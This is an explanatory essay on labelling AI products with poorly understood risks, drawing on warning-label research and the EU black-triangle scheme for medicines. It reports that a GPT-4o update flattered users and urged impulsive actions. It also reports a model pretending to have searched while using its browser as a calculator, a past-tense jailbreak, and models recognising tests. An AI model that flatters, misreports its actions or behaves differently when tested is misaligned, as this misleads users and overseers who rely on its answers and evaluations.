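# Safety labels for AI systems whose behaviour is not yet well understood

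## What a safety label says and what is unknown about AI systems

A safety label is a short text or symbol on or beside a product that describes its dangers, limits or safe use. Manufacturers put labels on medicine boxes and ladders, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes because a warning helps them in court. AI companies now label chatbots and other AI products, although nobody, including the companies, fully understands how these products go wrong.

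Labels contain several kinds of statement. A warning names a danger, usually with its consequence and a way to avoid it. A stepladder, for example, might be labelled "Do not stand on the top step. You can lose your balance and fall." A disclosure, such as "Contains peanuts" on a biscuit packet or "you are talking to an AI", states a fact and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. In a disclaimer, the maker or owner declines to vouch for something. An example is a car park sign refusing responsibility for belongings left in cars, which gives drivers no information about how often thefts happen there.

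A full warning has four parts: the danger, its consequence, its likelihood, and how to avoid it. The leaflet for an allergy tablet might have them all. The tablet causes drowsiness, a drowsy driver can crash, up to 1 in 10 people feel the effect, so do not drive until you know how the tablet affects you. Most labels outside medicine leave out the likelihood. A ladder maker doesn't print the number of falls per thousand climbs, and buyers hardly miss it, because anyone who has stood on a ladder can make a rough guess. Nobody has that kind of experience to fall back on with a product that is new to everyone. (Whether people read labels at all is a separate question, with a research literature of its own.)

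### What the writer of a warning has to know

How much a label can warn about depends on what its writer knows. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms in its title to argue that governments should collect reports of AI harms after release. A known unknown is a question people already know to ask, such as how a model (the trained system that produces a chatbot's answers) will behave in a sensitive setting. An unknown unknown is something nobody foresaw, such as a new capability or use. For labels, it helps to add a third case, in which the maker knows the danger and has measured it.

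| State of knowledge | Danger and consequence | Likelihood | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known danger, measured rate | Yes | Yes, for the version and users measured | Yes, if the maker knows the triggers |
| Known danger, unknown rate or triggers | Yes | Only "may" or "can" | Mostly general advice, such as "check important answers" |
| Danger nobody has yet seen | No | At most an upper limit, from tests that found nothing | General caution, and a place to report problems |

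Some AI failures have measured rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report rates for twenty kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the chatbot made by their employer, OpenAI. Automated graders read samples of real conversations. They marked 63.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as harassment and 3.7 as forbidden content about self-harm. A company could print these figures on a label, but it would have to update them often because they change from model to model. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies was 11.4 under GPT-5, 38.0 under GPT-5.1, 17.8 under GPT-5.2 and 39.0 under GPT-5.4.

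The same work describes a failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was measured within months. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI's researchers call calculator hacking. Before that release, nobody could have written any part of a warning about it. By GPT-5.4, the researchers could put its rate at 35.2 per 100,000 replies.

A company can know about a danger and still leave it off the label. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a 60-page system card, a technical report on the model's tests and limits. ChatGPT's opening screen listed only three short limitations, as Cleaveland and Newman (2023) pointed out in *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* OpenAI chose to include less on the screen than in the report. Dangers that no one knows about yet are a harder problem for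 labelling.

### A failure found after release

In the spring of 2025, sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong, was a known danger, but how often it occurred was unknown. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

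OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company "didn't catch" the problem in a GPT-4o update before launch. Results on the fixed test sets mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes reward agreement.

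On 24 April, someone at OpenAI could have written "this version may flatter you and encourage rash decisions", but not how often or in which conversations it would do so. Nobody wrote that warning. The company expected a subtle change, did not announce it in advance, and later admitted that its release notes had too little detail.

Pre-release checks stop some models. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, so users never needed a label for whatever those checks found. The failures that labels still need to cover will therefore tend to be the ones that tests are bad at finding.

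### Why AI failures are hard to characterise

Unlike a kettle, which takes only water, a chatbot accepts any sentence in any language, and small changes in wording can change its response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to produce, mentions that people have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Test designers cannot list every such rewording in advance, let alone every purpose for which people will use the product.

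Behaviour also depends on context. In one experiment covered by Bengio and colleagues' survey, researchers tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The models' rate of errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

A less serious case shows how long it can take to find a trigger. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff noticed in November 2025, but they didn't connect the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality until after GPT-5.4 came out the following March. That personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In training it, the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit had then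 spread to replies outside the Nerdy setting. By the time staff worked this out, the next model was already in training and had picked up the habit too. If the problem had been wrong drug doses instead, for about four months the company could have described the symptom on a label but couldn't have told anyone how to avoid it.

Then there are updates. The label on a drill describes the drill in the box for as long as the drill lasts, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Even between releases the product does not hold still. Williams and colleagues found that the typical swing in a misbehaviour rate during one model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. (They caution that the company adjusts a model's standing instructions while it is in service, which muddies the comparison.)

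Finally, tests cover far fewer queries than real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day. Tests are also easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classed as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test set, but only 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good score may not describe how it behaves with users. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI.

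### What a clean test result can rule out

If a company runs *n* independent test conversations and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. When the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* conversations go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if its probability is below 5%, so the bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. That value is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Medical researchers use the same shortcut. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling studies of side effects, recommends it for trials in which no patient came to harm, and cautions that zero recorded events don't show a treatment to be harmless.

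With 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The table assumes 10 million conversations a day, so this bound allows up to 3,000 failures a day. That volume is modest for a popular chatbot. OpenAI had over a billion active users by July 2026, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and would reach 10 million conversations a day if one user in a hundred had one conversation daily.

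| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests show nothing | Failures per day at 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 |

In the third row, the company expects 0.1 failures in its whole test run, so it has about a 90% chance of seeing none, yet the failure happens about a hundred times a day after release. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 conversations without a failure. Larger tests can still miss rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is again about 90%.

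In practice the limit is somewhat higher, because someone has to notice the failure. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably pick up an uncatalogued kind of misbehaviour only once it had occurred ten times in the sample. With some 700,000 replies, and an allowance for up to ten new kinds at once, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. The simple 3/*n* rule would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000.

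A test that finds no dangerous answers can still help estimate the risk across many more queries. A query that produced a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on the five-hundredth attempt, so Jones and colleagues estimate each query's chance of producing a bad answer and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but rather imprecise for a number on a label.

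This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real conversation in a hundred lasts for hours, one in ten of those ends badly, and the test set contains no conversations that long. The true failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, more than three times the supposed upper bound, and the company could run a million more short tests without seeing a failure. Drug trials have a similar weakness. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how people who volunteer for a study can differ from the patients who later take the drug, so a sound trial result may not apply to those patients.

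The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If engineers generate 10,000 conversations from 100 templates, and each template passes or fails as a whole, they have effectively run 100 tests and the bound is 3%. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests better reflect real use by building them from real conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the replies to forecast how often problems would occur after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates later seen in service. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall. The largest error was for calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 per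 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between their simulated set-up and the live product. In a category called emotional reliance, they forecast 10.6 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 32.1, so a label printed on release day with that forecast would have understated the rate by a factor of three.

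## How people read product safety warnings

Even an accurate warning works only if people notice it, understand it, remember it at the right moment, believe it and act on it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied these steps for more than forty years, mostly with cigarettes, household chemicals, alcohol and medicines. People do respond to warnings, though often only a little, and their response depends heavily on what they would have to do to follow the warning. Experiments on AI warnings are newer and are covered later, with the chatbot cases.

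### From the label to the action

The best-known model of how people process warnings is the communication–human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues published in 1999. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes how a warning starts from a source, such as a manufacturer, and travels through a channel, such as a sticker or a recorded voice. The remaining stages happen in the person who receives it: attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and finally behaviour. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) describes a later version that splits attention in two, because a person may glance at a label and look away before reading it. That version also puts memory alongside comprehension and includes the surroundings, such as poor lighting,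 other text on the box or other people in the room.

People can drop out at any stage of responding to a warning, so the losses compound. If four out of five people who reached each of five stages got through it, only about a third of the original group would act on the warning.

Designers can do a lot to get a label noticed. Large bold print, strong contrast, colour, a thick border and a position close to the hazard all help. But many people notice a label without reading it. *Safety Signs & Labels* (Young, Frantz and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which 84 people set up an office, believing that the researchers wanted to see how they arranged furniture and supplies. A label with an instruction to load the bottom drawer first was stuck across the front of a two-drawer file cabinet, so that nobody could open a drawer without removing it. 98% of the people noticed the label,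 57% read at least some of it, none read all of it, and 14 people (17%) loaded the bottom drawer first. Ten of those 14 had not read any of the label, so its text guided at most four people.

People who read a warning's text may still not understand the danger. Wogalter and colleagues recommend a signal word such as DANGER, followed by the hazard, its consequence and an instruction, each as explicit as space allows. They prefer "Severe lung injury can result" to "You could be injured", and naming a particular mask to mentioning protective equipment. Their list does not include the likelihood of harm, although they note that people remember a warning better when it includes injury statistics. Signal words are less informative than they seem, because people rank DANGER highest and NOTICE lowest but do not reliably distinguish WARNING from CAUTION. The American standards body, ANSI, requires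 that 85% of the public understand a symbol, while its international counterpart requires 67%, so a symbol can meet the international standard even if a third of people do not understand it.

*Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter in a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones, and specific information better than general advice such as "consult your doctor". These findings are hard to apply together, because specific information usually takes more words.

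Readers also have to remember a warning when they need it, which may be weeks after opening the box. *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010) tested whether a label can remind people of something they have already read elsewhere. Participants spent varying amounts of time with a manual that contained safety instructions, then installed a computer memory module, which static electricity can ruin. More of them took the precautions if they had spent longer with the manual, and also if the product carried a label. The label added to the manual's effect even for people who already knew about the hazard. An explicit label worked better than a general one, however long participants had spent with the manual.

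People can remember a warning without believing it. Andrews notes that frequent drinkers tend to know the warnings on American alcohol bottles, but find them less believable than occasional drinkers and non-drinkers do. But people who have been hurt by a consumer product, or know somebody who has, say they intend to take more care.

The last stage is action, where effort and inconvenience can affect whether people comply. Young and colleagues describe two field studies with very different results. In the first, researchers watched 420 racquetball players at a university whose courts had signs about protective eyewear. Only 10% of the players wore it, whether the sign was plain text or a full ANSI design with a signal word and a symbol. In the second, researchers put a scaffold in front of a building with three adjacent doors and watched 4,620 people approach. A sign about overhead construction,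 with a request to use the centre door, significantly increased the share who avoided the hazardous doors, again regardless of its format. Walking a few steps to another door is less trouble than finding and wearing goggles, which may explain much of the difference, though the studies also differed in other ways.

### How large the effects are

Researchers combine experiments that measured different things by converting the results to a common scale, such as the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. An *r* of 0 means that knowing whether somebody saw a warning doesn't help predict what that person did, and an *r* of 1 means that it allows a perfect prediction. The square of *r* is the share of the variance (the differences between people's results) that is associated with the warning.

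Another scale is Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If shoppers who see a warning buy an average of 9 sugary drinks a month, shoppers who don't see it buy 10, and the standard deviation is 5, then *d* is −0.2. By the usual rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4).

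The most detailed meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of warning labels is an essay in Purmehdi's doctoral thesis, *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016). Purmehdi and three co-authors published the essay in a journal as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017). It groups 243 effect sizes, from 66 articles with 33,243 participants in all, by the stage that each study measured. It also separates labels meant to make people cut down or stop, as on cigarettes and alcohol, from labels meant to make people use a product safely, as on chemicals and tools.

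| Stage measured | Labels to cut down or stop: *r* (95% interval) | Labels for safe use: *r* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 (.20 to .44) | .35 (.25 to .46) |
| Comprehension | .37 (.20 to .55) | .29 (.17 to .42) |
| Recall | .31 (.19 to .44) | .32 (.22 to .41) |
| Judgement | .22 (.13 to .30) | .21 (.10 to .33) |
| Behaviour | .18 (.09 to .27) | .39 (.31 to .47) |

The two kinds of label seem to have much the same effects up to and including judgement, but they differ in their effects on behaviour. An *r* of .18 corresponds to about 3% of the variance and a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.37, while an *r* of .39 corresponds to about 15% of the variance and a *d* of roughly 0.85.

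Percentages of variance make these effects sound smaller than they are in practice. If 100 people get a warning, another 100 don't, and half of the 200 behave safely, an *r* of .18 means that 59 people with the warning and 41 without it behave safely. With an *r* of .39, the numbers are about 70 and 30.

Purmehdi offers three reasons for the gap. A chemical burn is immediate and certain enough to be credible, whereas cancer is decades away and most smokers have heard of somebody who smoked for years and stayed healthy. Goggles let the buyer go on using the cleaning product, but a smoker who follows the warning has to give the product up. And a label that condemns the habit may prompt smokers to defend it, because they regard smoking as part of who they are. All three are plausible, but they are explanations after the fact, and addiction must account for some of the difference too. What the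 table does suggest is that safe-use labels did not succeed by being more convincing, since the judgement figures are almost identical. (Even that is a little shaky. Many of the studies measured both judgement and behaviour, but some measured only one of them, so the two rows do not describe exactly the same readers.)

Purmehdi also proposes rewriting some of the weaker labels as instructions for safe use. For example, the label on a sugary drink might give the number of minutes of running needed to burn off its calories. None of the studies in the meta-analysis tested that idea.

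Only 52 of the 243 effect sizes compare a label with no label, and their average effect across all stages is .24. Most of the others compare one design or setting with another, such as a large label with a small one, so the averages of .18 and .39 do not simply measure what a company would gain by adding a label to a product that had none. The behaviour category also includes stated intentions to buy, smoke or quit. Results varied widely between studies, and for behaviour overall, the plausible results in a single study ranged from −.30, meaning the label backfires, to .88.

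Earlier meta-analyses drew on much less data. In 1997 Eli Cox and colleagues pooled 15 studies and found that warnings increased safe behaviour on average, though in a few cases people did the opposite. In 2004 Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main analysed 72 effect sizes from 39 papers. They were the first to break the results down by stage, and they found that vivid labels, labels on the product itself and unfamiliar products were all associated with more attention. None of the factors they examined affected comprehension. They had too few studies to separate colour from shape or pictures, so they grouped such features as "vividness".

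Purmehdi had three times as many effect sizes, enough to measure the features in that category separately. A more noticeable position on the product had an effect of .32, better wording .25, a more striking label shape .22 and more prominent text .19. Pictures that only caught the eye had an effect of .03, indistinguishable from zero. Frightening pictures had an effect of .23, but researchers had tested those only on cigarettes.

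Prior publicity, where people had come across the warning in advertising or other promotional material as well as on the product, had the largest effect in the analysis (.49). This fits Smith's finding that labels can serve as reminders. But the estimate is based on only six effect sizes and 622 people, and its interval runs from .27 to .72, so publicity may be far more useful than any change to the label, or no more useful than a better position on the product.

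### Cigarette packs and sugary drinks

Researchers have studied cigarette warnings more than any others. Across 37 experiments with 33,613 participants, picture warnings beat text-only warnings on 12 of 17 measures, none of which was actual smoking. Pictures attracted more attention (*d* = 0.79), provoked stronger negative feelings (0.54) and raised smokers' intention to quit (0.54). People also resented them more than text (0.50). Pictures made no difference to how well people remembered the text or to how likely they thought smoking was to harm them (0.02). So the pictures apparently changed people's feelings about smoking and their plans without changing their estimate of the risk.

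Studies of sugary drinks have measured actual buying and drinking. *Sugary drink warnings* (Grummon and Hall, 2020) pooled 23 experiments with 16,241 people that compared warnings against no label, a neutral label or a plain calorie count.

| Outcome | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 0.69 |
| Thinking about health effects | 0.65 |
| Belief that the drinks are healthy | −0.22 |
| Belief that the drinks are likely to cause disease | 0.15 |
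| Hypothetical choices | −0.32 |
| Actual buying and drinking | −0.17 |

The warnings' effect on what people actually bought or drank was about a quarter of their effect on emotions and about half of their effect on choices in made-up shopping tasks. The effect size was *d* = −0.17 (interval −0.30 to −0.04), which means that about 57% of the people who saw no warning consumed more than the average person who saw one. This effect is modest, but it could still matter for a product that millions of people buy every week, and labels are cheap.

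Grummon and Hall also compared two kinds of wording. Health warnings, such as "Beverages with added sugar contribute to obesity", state a consequence, and they reduced hypothetical purchases about twice as much (*d* = 0.35) as nutrient warnings, such as "High in sugar" (*d* = 0.18). In the terms set out earlier, "High in sugar" is close to a disclosure, since buyers have to work out for themselves why it matters.

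### What people already believe about medicines

People who buy medicine without a prescription may never speak to a doctor, so the label has to make clear who should take the drug, how much, and when to stop. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews two decades of research on the standard American format, the Drug Facts Label. In one survey, 48% of people said they always read the instructions on pain relievers before use. In another, 42% said they read everything on the label when taking a medicine for the first time, and 26% said they read the active ingredients.

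People answer well when researchers show them a label and ask questions about it. For the heartburn drug omeprazole, 95% understood that the dose was one tablet and 91% that the course lasted 14 days. But in a study of actual use, 19% of people did not meet the label's six conditions for taking the drug, and 21% did not follow the dosing schedule.

The result was more extreme for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug under consideration for sale without a prescription. Around 90% of people understood each warning on its label. But when FDA reviewers checked 209 people who believed they could start taking the drug at once, only three were right on every condition. Misreading one item in ten cannot explain that, because about 53% of people would still get six independent items right. People probably had more trouble applying the conditions to themselves, since they had to combine their age, cholesterol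 level, medical history and other medicines, and some may not have known all of those facts.

Prior beliefs can override a label that people have read and understood. Many consumers think that anything sold without a prescription is nearly free of risk, even at the wrong dose. Some think they can choose their own dose, and they are more likely to exceed the limits for common products. In a study of one group of heartburn medicines, 68% of people said the label had little or no influence on their decision. In a separate study, 54% of people who bought such medicines did not meet the label's conditions for use.

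Specific wording can weaken these beliefs. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is safe at the recommended dose but can damage the liver above it. When researchers tested labels that clearly named liver damage and explained what to do after an overdose, people answered more accurately about how they would act than they did with the existing label. In a comparison of several warnings about combining the drug with alcohol, people best remembered one in red print that stated the hazard explicitly. Catlin and Brass point out that both tests took place in simulated settings, so the results show what people understood and intended to do, not whether the warnings prevented liver damage.

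The medicine studies suggest that users who already think of a chatbot as harmless software will often go on thinking so despite a general caution on its label.

### Repetition, familiarity and crowded labels

A pack-a-day smoker might see the warning on the pack some 7,300 times a year. The more often people meet a warning, the less likely they are to notice it the next time, an effect that researchers call habituation. Wogalter and colleagues describe one remedy. When researchers rotated several different warnings on alcohol labels instead of repeating a single one, people ended up knowing significantly more about the hazards. (The best physiological evidence on habituation comes from computer security warnings, which come up later with OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label.)

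Familiarity with a product has a similar effect even when the warning itself is new. In one study that Smith reviews, LaRue and Cohen had 35 people rate 12 products and found a correlation of −.66 between familiarity and the likelihood of reading a warning. In another, Godfrey and colleagues found a correlation of −.50 between familiarity and looking for a warning on mildly hazardous products such as dishwashing detergent, but no significant link for pesticides and turpentine. People seem to stay alert around products they think of as dangerous, however well they know them. Most of these figures come from people's ratings of their own likely behaviour, so they probably reflect attitudes more than what people actually do.

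The evidence on habituation is less clear when many studies are pooled. Purmehdi expected frequent exposure to strengthen a warning's effect because repeated reminders would keep people thinking about the danger. The pooled effect was .12, with an interval from −.004 to .23, so the data neither confirmed the theory nor ruled it out. The effect may rise with the first few exposures and then fall, but existing studies used either very few or very many exposures, and nobody has located a turning point.

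One concern is that the sheer number of warnings wears people out, and the usual example is California's Proposition 65, which has put cancer warnings on a vast range of goods. Andrews lists conditions under which repeated warnings desensitise people, including false alarms, exaggeration and the absence of any immediate harm. However, Purmehdi looked for a decline in the effectiveness of warnings over the decades of research and found no significant trend. In *Crying Wolf or Ever Vigilant*, Main and Darke (2020) varied the number and strength of the warnings that people saw first, then showed them a warning for a different product. The earlier warnings made people take the later risk more seriously and behave more safely, which Main and Darke attribute to a goal of self-protection that the first warnings had aroused. Their result does not contradict the evidence on habituation, because they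 tested spillover between different products and not the effect of seeing the same sentence every day.

Too many warnings can crowd a single label. Catlin and Brass observe that advisers often recommend adding a warning to a medicine label without any consumer testing, and that each addition makes the label longer and more complex. Highlighting one danger may also draw attention away from the others. But if the details move to a longer document, many people may not read them. Mehlenbacher and colleagues asked 365 people about the manual for the car they drove most. 59% said they had read it, and those people reported reading about 53% of the text, so the average across everyone surveyed was less than a third of the manual. A chatbot company that keeps its warning short and puts the rest in a system card can expect even fewer readers, because hardly anybody receives a system card with the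 product.

### How far to trust the evidence

Most of these studies are short. In 97% of the 37 cigarette experiments, participants attended a single session, and in 86% they saw each warning only once. Researchers took measurements immediately afterwards in all but one. Such studies can show whether a warning makes an impression, but not whether the impression lasts until the smoker next buys a pack.

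Many experiments also require participants to view a warning on a screen before answering questions, so they don't test whether people would notice it on a real label, which many may not. The drug-label studies go further and let people consult the label while they answer. Even the studies of actual use ask people to keep diaries or fill in questionnaires, which reminds them that somebody is checking. Catlin and Brass therefore treat the results as idealised estimates of what happens after a drug goes on sale.

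The most serious weakness is the use of intentions in place of behaviour. Researchers have a good excuse, since they can't ethically expose people to real chemical burns, and watching people in the field is expensive. But the substitute can mislead badly. Young and colleagues describe an experiment in which 37 people mixed what they took to be hazardous chemicals beneath a sign about gloves and goggles. Afterwards the participants rated how likely they would be to wear the equipment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ANSI-style sign scored 87.6 and the plain one 69.1, a significant difference. During the task itself, nobody had looked at either sign before starting to mix. (All four authors of the review worked for a consultancy in safety and product liability, a field with a stake in the question, but the experiment was other people's work.)

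The measured effect also depends on the research method. In Purmehdi's analysis, the average effect was .14 in surveys, .32 in laboratory experiments with an unwarned control group and .31 in field experiments. Surveys pick up other influences from everyday life, which can hide a real effect, so a low survey figure doesn't prove that a label has failed. The field result suggests that the laboratory setting alone does not create the effects. Three statistical tests found no signs that journals had published only studies with favourable results.

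Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers in advertisements benefit consumers. Andrews reviewed nearly six decades of research and concludes that warnings and disclosures can work if their designers consider the audience, its prior beliefs, the content and the means of delivery. He adds that they cannot make up for flaws in a product's design and that their effects may fade without reinforcement. Green and Armstrong were writing about disclaimers in advertising and Andrews mainly about warnings, so their positions conflict less than they appear to. The real-world evidence Andrews cites is modest. Six months after warning labels appeared on American alcohol, drinking during pregnancy had fallen by a small but significant amount among lighter drinkers.

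Labels seem to work best when they name a specific action the reader can take, although none of these studies was designed to test this as a general rule. The scaffold sign named one, as did the instructions to wear gloves or goggles in many of the safe-use studies. Writing such an instruction requires knowing what triggers the danger and what prevents it. Andrews recommends that writers of warnings first ask experts which facts matter most to how the risk arises. For a poorly understood danger, such as the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the experts may not know.

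## The black triangle on newly approved medicines

Medicine regulators regularly have to approve a label before anyone knows all of a product's dangers. A trial with 3,000 patients, for example, will probably miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. Since 2013 the European Union has put a black triangle (▼) on medicines that regulators are watching especially closely, usually because less is known about them than about other medicines. The triangle is meant to encourage patients and health professionals to report side effects, and doesn't indicate a specific danger.

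The scheme is officially called additional monitoring. The triangle appears next to a short statement in the leaflet inside the pack and in a longer document for professionals. The European Commission's *national and European Medicines Agency experience regarding the list of medicines* (2019) reproduces the leaflet version, which says that the medicine is under additional monitoring and that this will allow quick identification of new safety information. It then says, "You can help by reporting any side effects you may get," and refers the reader to the instructions for reporting.

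The black triangle statement is a disclosure that the medicine is being monitored, with a request to report side effects. The request is unusual because it mainly helps people who take the medicine later, whereas an instruction to wear goggles protects the wearer. The statement gives no reason for the monitoring, so readers have to infer that the medicine is new or that the evidence about it is limited.

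The UK had used a black triangle for many years before the EU adopted one. When the EU-wide scheme began, the British medicines regulator's notice *Black Triangle (▼) medicines part of an EU-wide scheme* (MHRA, 2013) asked health professionals to explain to patients that the symbol does not mean a medicine is unsafe. In the UK, professionals should report every suspected reaction to a triangle medicine, but only serious or unexpected reactions to an established one (Thorne, Bruggink and colleagues, *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, 2018). These reports go to the Yellow Card Scheme, which was set up in 1964 after doctors had linked the anti-sickness drug thalidomide to birth defects.

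### Which medicines carry it, and for how long

| Reason for the triangle | When it comes off |
|---|---|
| An active substance that was in no EU medicine on 1 January 2011 | After five years |
| A biological medicine, such as a vaccine, authorised after that date | After five years |
| Conditional approval, which lets patients have a badly needed medicine while the company gathers more data | When the company has met the conditions |
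| Approval under exceptional circumstances, where full data are out of reach, for example because the disease is so rare | When the company has met the conditions |
| A duty to carry out a safety study after approval, or to record side effects more strictly | When the company has met that duty |

The five-year limit applies regardless of how many patients have taken a medicine, so a rarely prescribed medicine can lose its triangle after much less use than a popular one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) updates the list of triangle medicines every month. Changes take longer to reach the leaflets in packs, because pharmacies keep selling older stock.

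The last reason in the table, a required safety study, caused problems. The EU added it in 2012, over the reservations of some member states. The first list, in April 2013, had 105 medicines. By December 2016 it had 2,099, and 88% of them were there because regulators had required a safety study. Many of these had been on the market for years. Only 9% were listed because they contained a new active substance. The triangle was supposed to identify medicines with a limited record, but most of the products that carried it were not new.

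The EU also lists products individually, so one brand of a drug could have a triangle while another brand with the same active substance had none. Some national regulators told EMA's safety committee that patients had asked about this and assumed the unmarked brand was safer. The committee suggested either listing whole substances or no longer treating required studies as a reason to list a product.

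### Who notices it and what they think it means

In the autumn of 2017 EMA ran an online survey in all the EU's official languages and received 2,918 responses, slightly more than half of them from health professionals. Januskiene, Segec and colleagues (2020) report in *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors* that 51% had seen the triangle and its statement before. When EMA asked people to explain the symbol in their own words, 36% did so correctly, 20% misunderstood it, 25% left the question blank, 10% wrote too little to judge and 9% didn't know.

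Pharmacists, who handle these leaflets every day, did best. Among them, 83% had seen the triangle and 45% understood it, compared with 30% and 29% of patients. Pharmacists were therefore nearly three times as likely as patients to have seen the symbol, but only about one and a half times as likely to understand it.

Of the people who had seen the triangle before, 48% understood it, compared with 24% of those who had not. Januskiene and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness campaigns help. That may be right, but pharmacists were more likely both to have seen the symbol and to have learned about it at work, so the gap doesn't show how much a patient would gain from seeing it more often. The UK had used a similar symbol for many years, yet 37% of its respondents understood the triangle and 23% misunderstood it, about the same as everywhere else.

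Some of those who misunderstood thought the "drug is toxic" or that it caused more side effects than other drugs, and at least one person took the triangle for a washing instruction. Under the rather strict marking, a correct answer had to mention side-effect reporting or that the drug was new. "Unknown safety profile" counted as a misunderstanding, although it is close to the reason regulators give. Some of the 20% had therefore roughly understood the message. But people who read the triangle as a sign of toxicity might refuse a medicine they need. One national regulator told EMA of signs that some patients were avoiding medicines with the triangle.

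All of these figures probably make the scheme look better than it is. EMA and patient organisations shared the survey link through their own networks, so it reached people with an unusual interest in medicines, and Portugal, Germany and Italy supplied 49% of the responses. In a 2016 survey by the rare-disease organisation EURORDIS, only 20% of patients had seen a triangle.

Health professionals could tell patients about the triangle when patients don't read the leaflet, but many don't. Sandberg, Ehlers and colleagues (2021), in *Regulation Awareness and Experience of Additional Monitoring among Healthcare Professionals in Finland*, surveyed 234 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in 2019, six years after the triangle was introduced. About a quarter of all respondents, and some 40% of the doctors and nurses, had never noticed it. Among those who worked with patients and knew about the additional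 monitoring scheme, 40% always or often knew which medicines it covered, and 53% rarely or never mentioned it to patients. The pharmacists' most common reason for not mentioning it was that the information would be useless or harmful to the patient. Only 21 of the 234 professionals had ever had a question about it from a patient.

Thorne and colleagues found a similar split among 125 British cancer clinicians. Given a set of options, 87% of pharmacists but only 38% of oncologists picked the triangle's correct meaning. Oncologists prescribe many new drugs, so they are the people regulators would most like to hear from.

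### Whether it brings in more reports

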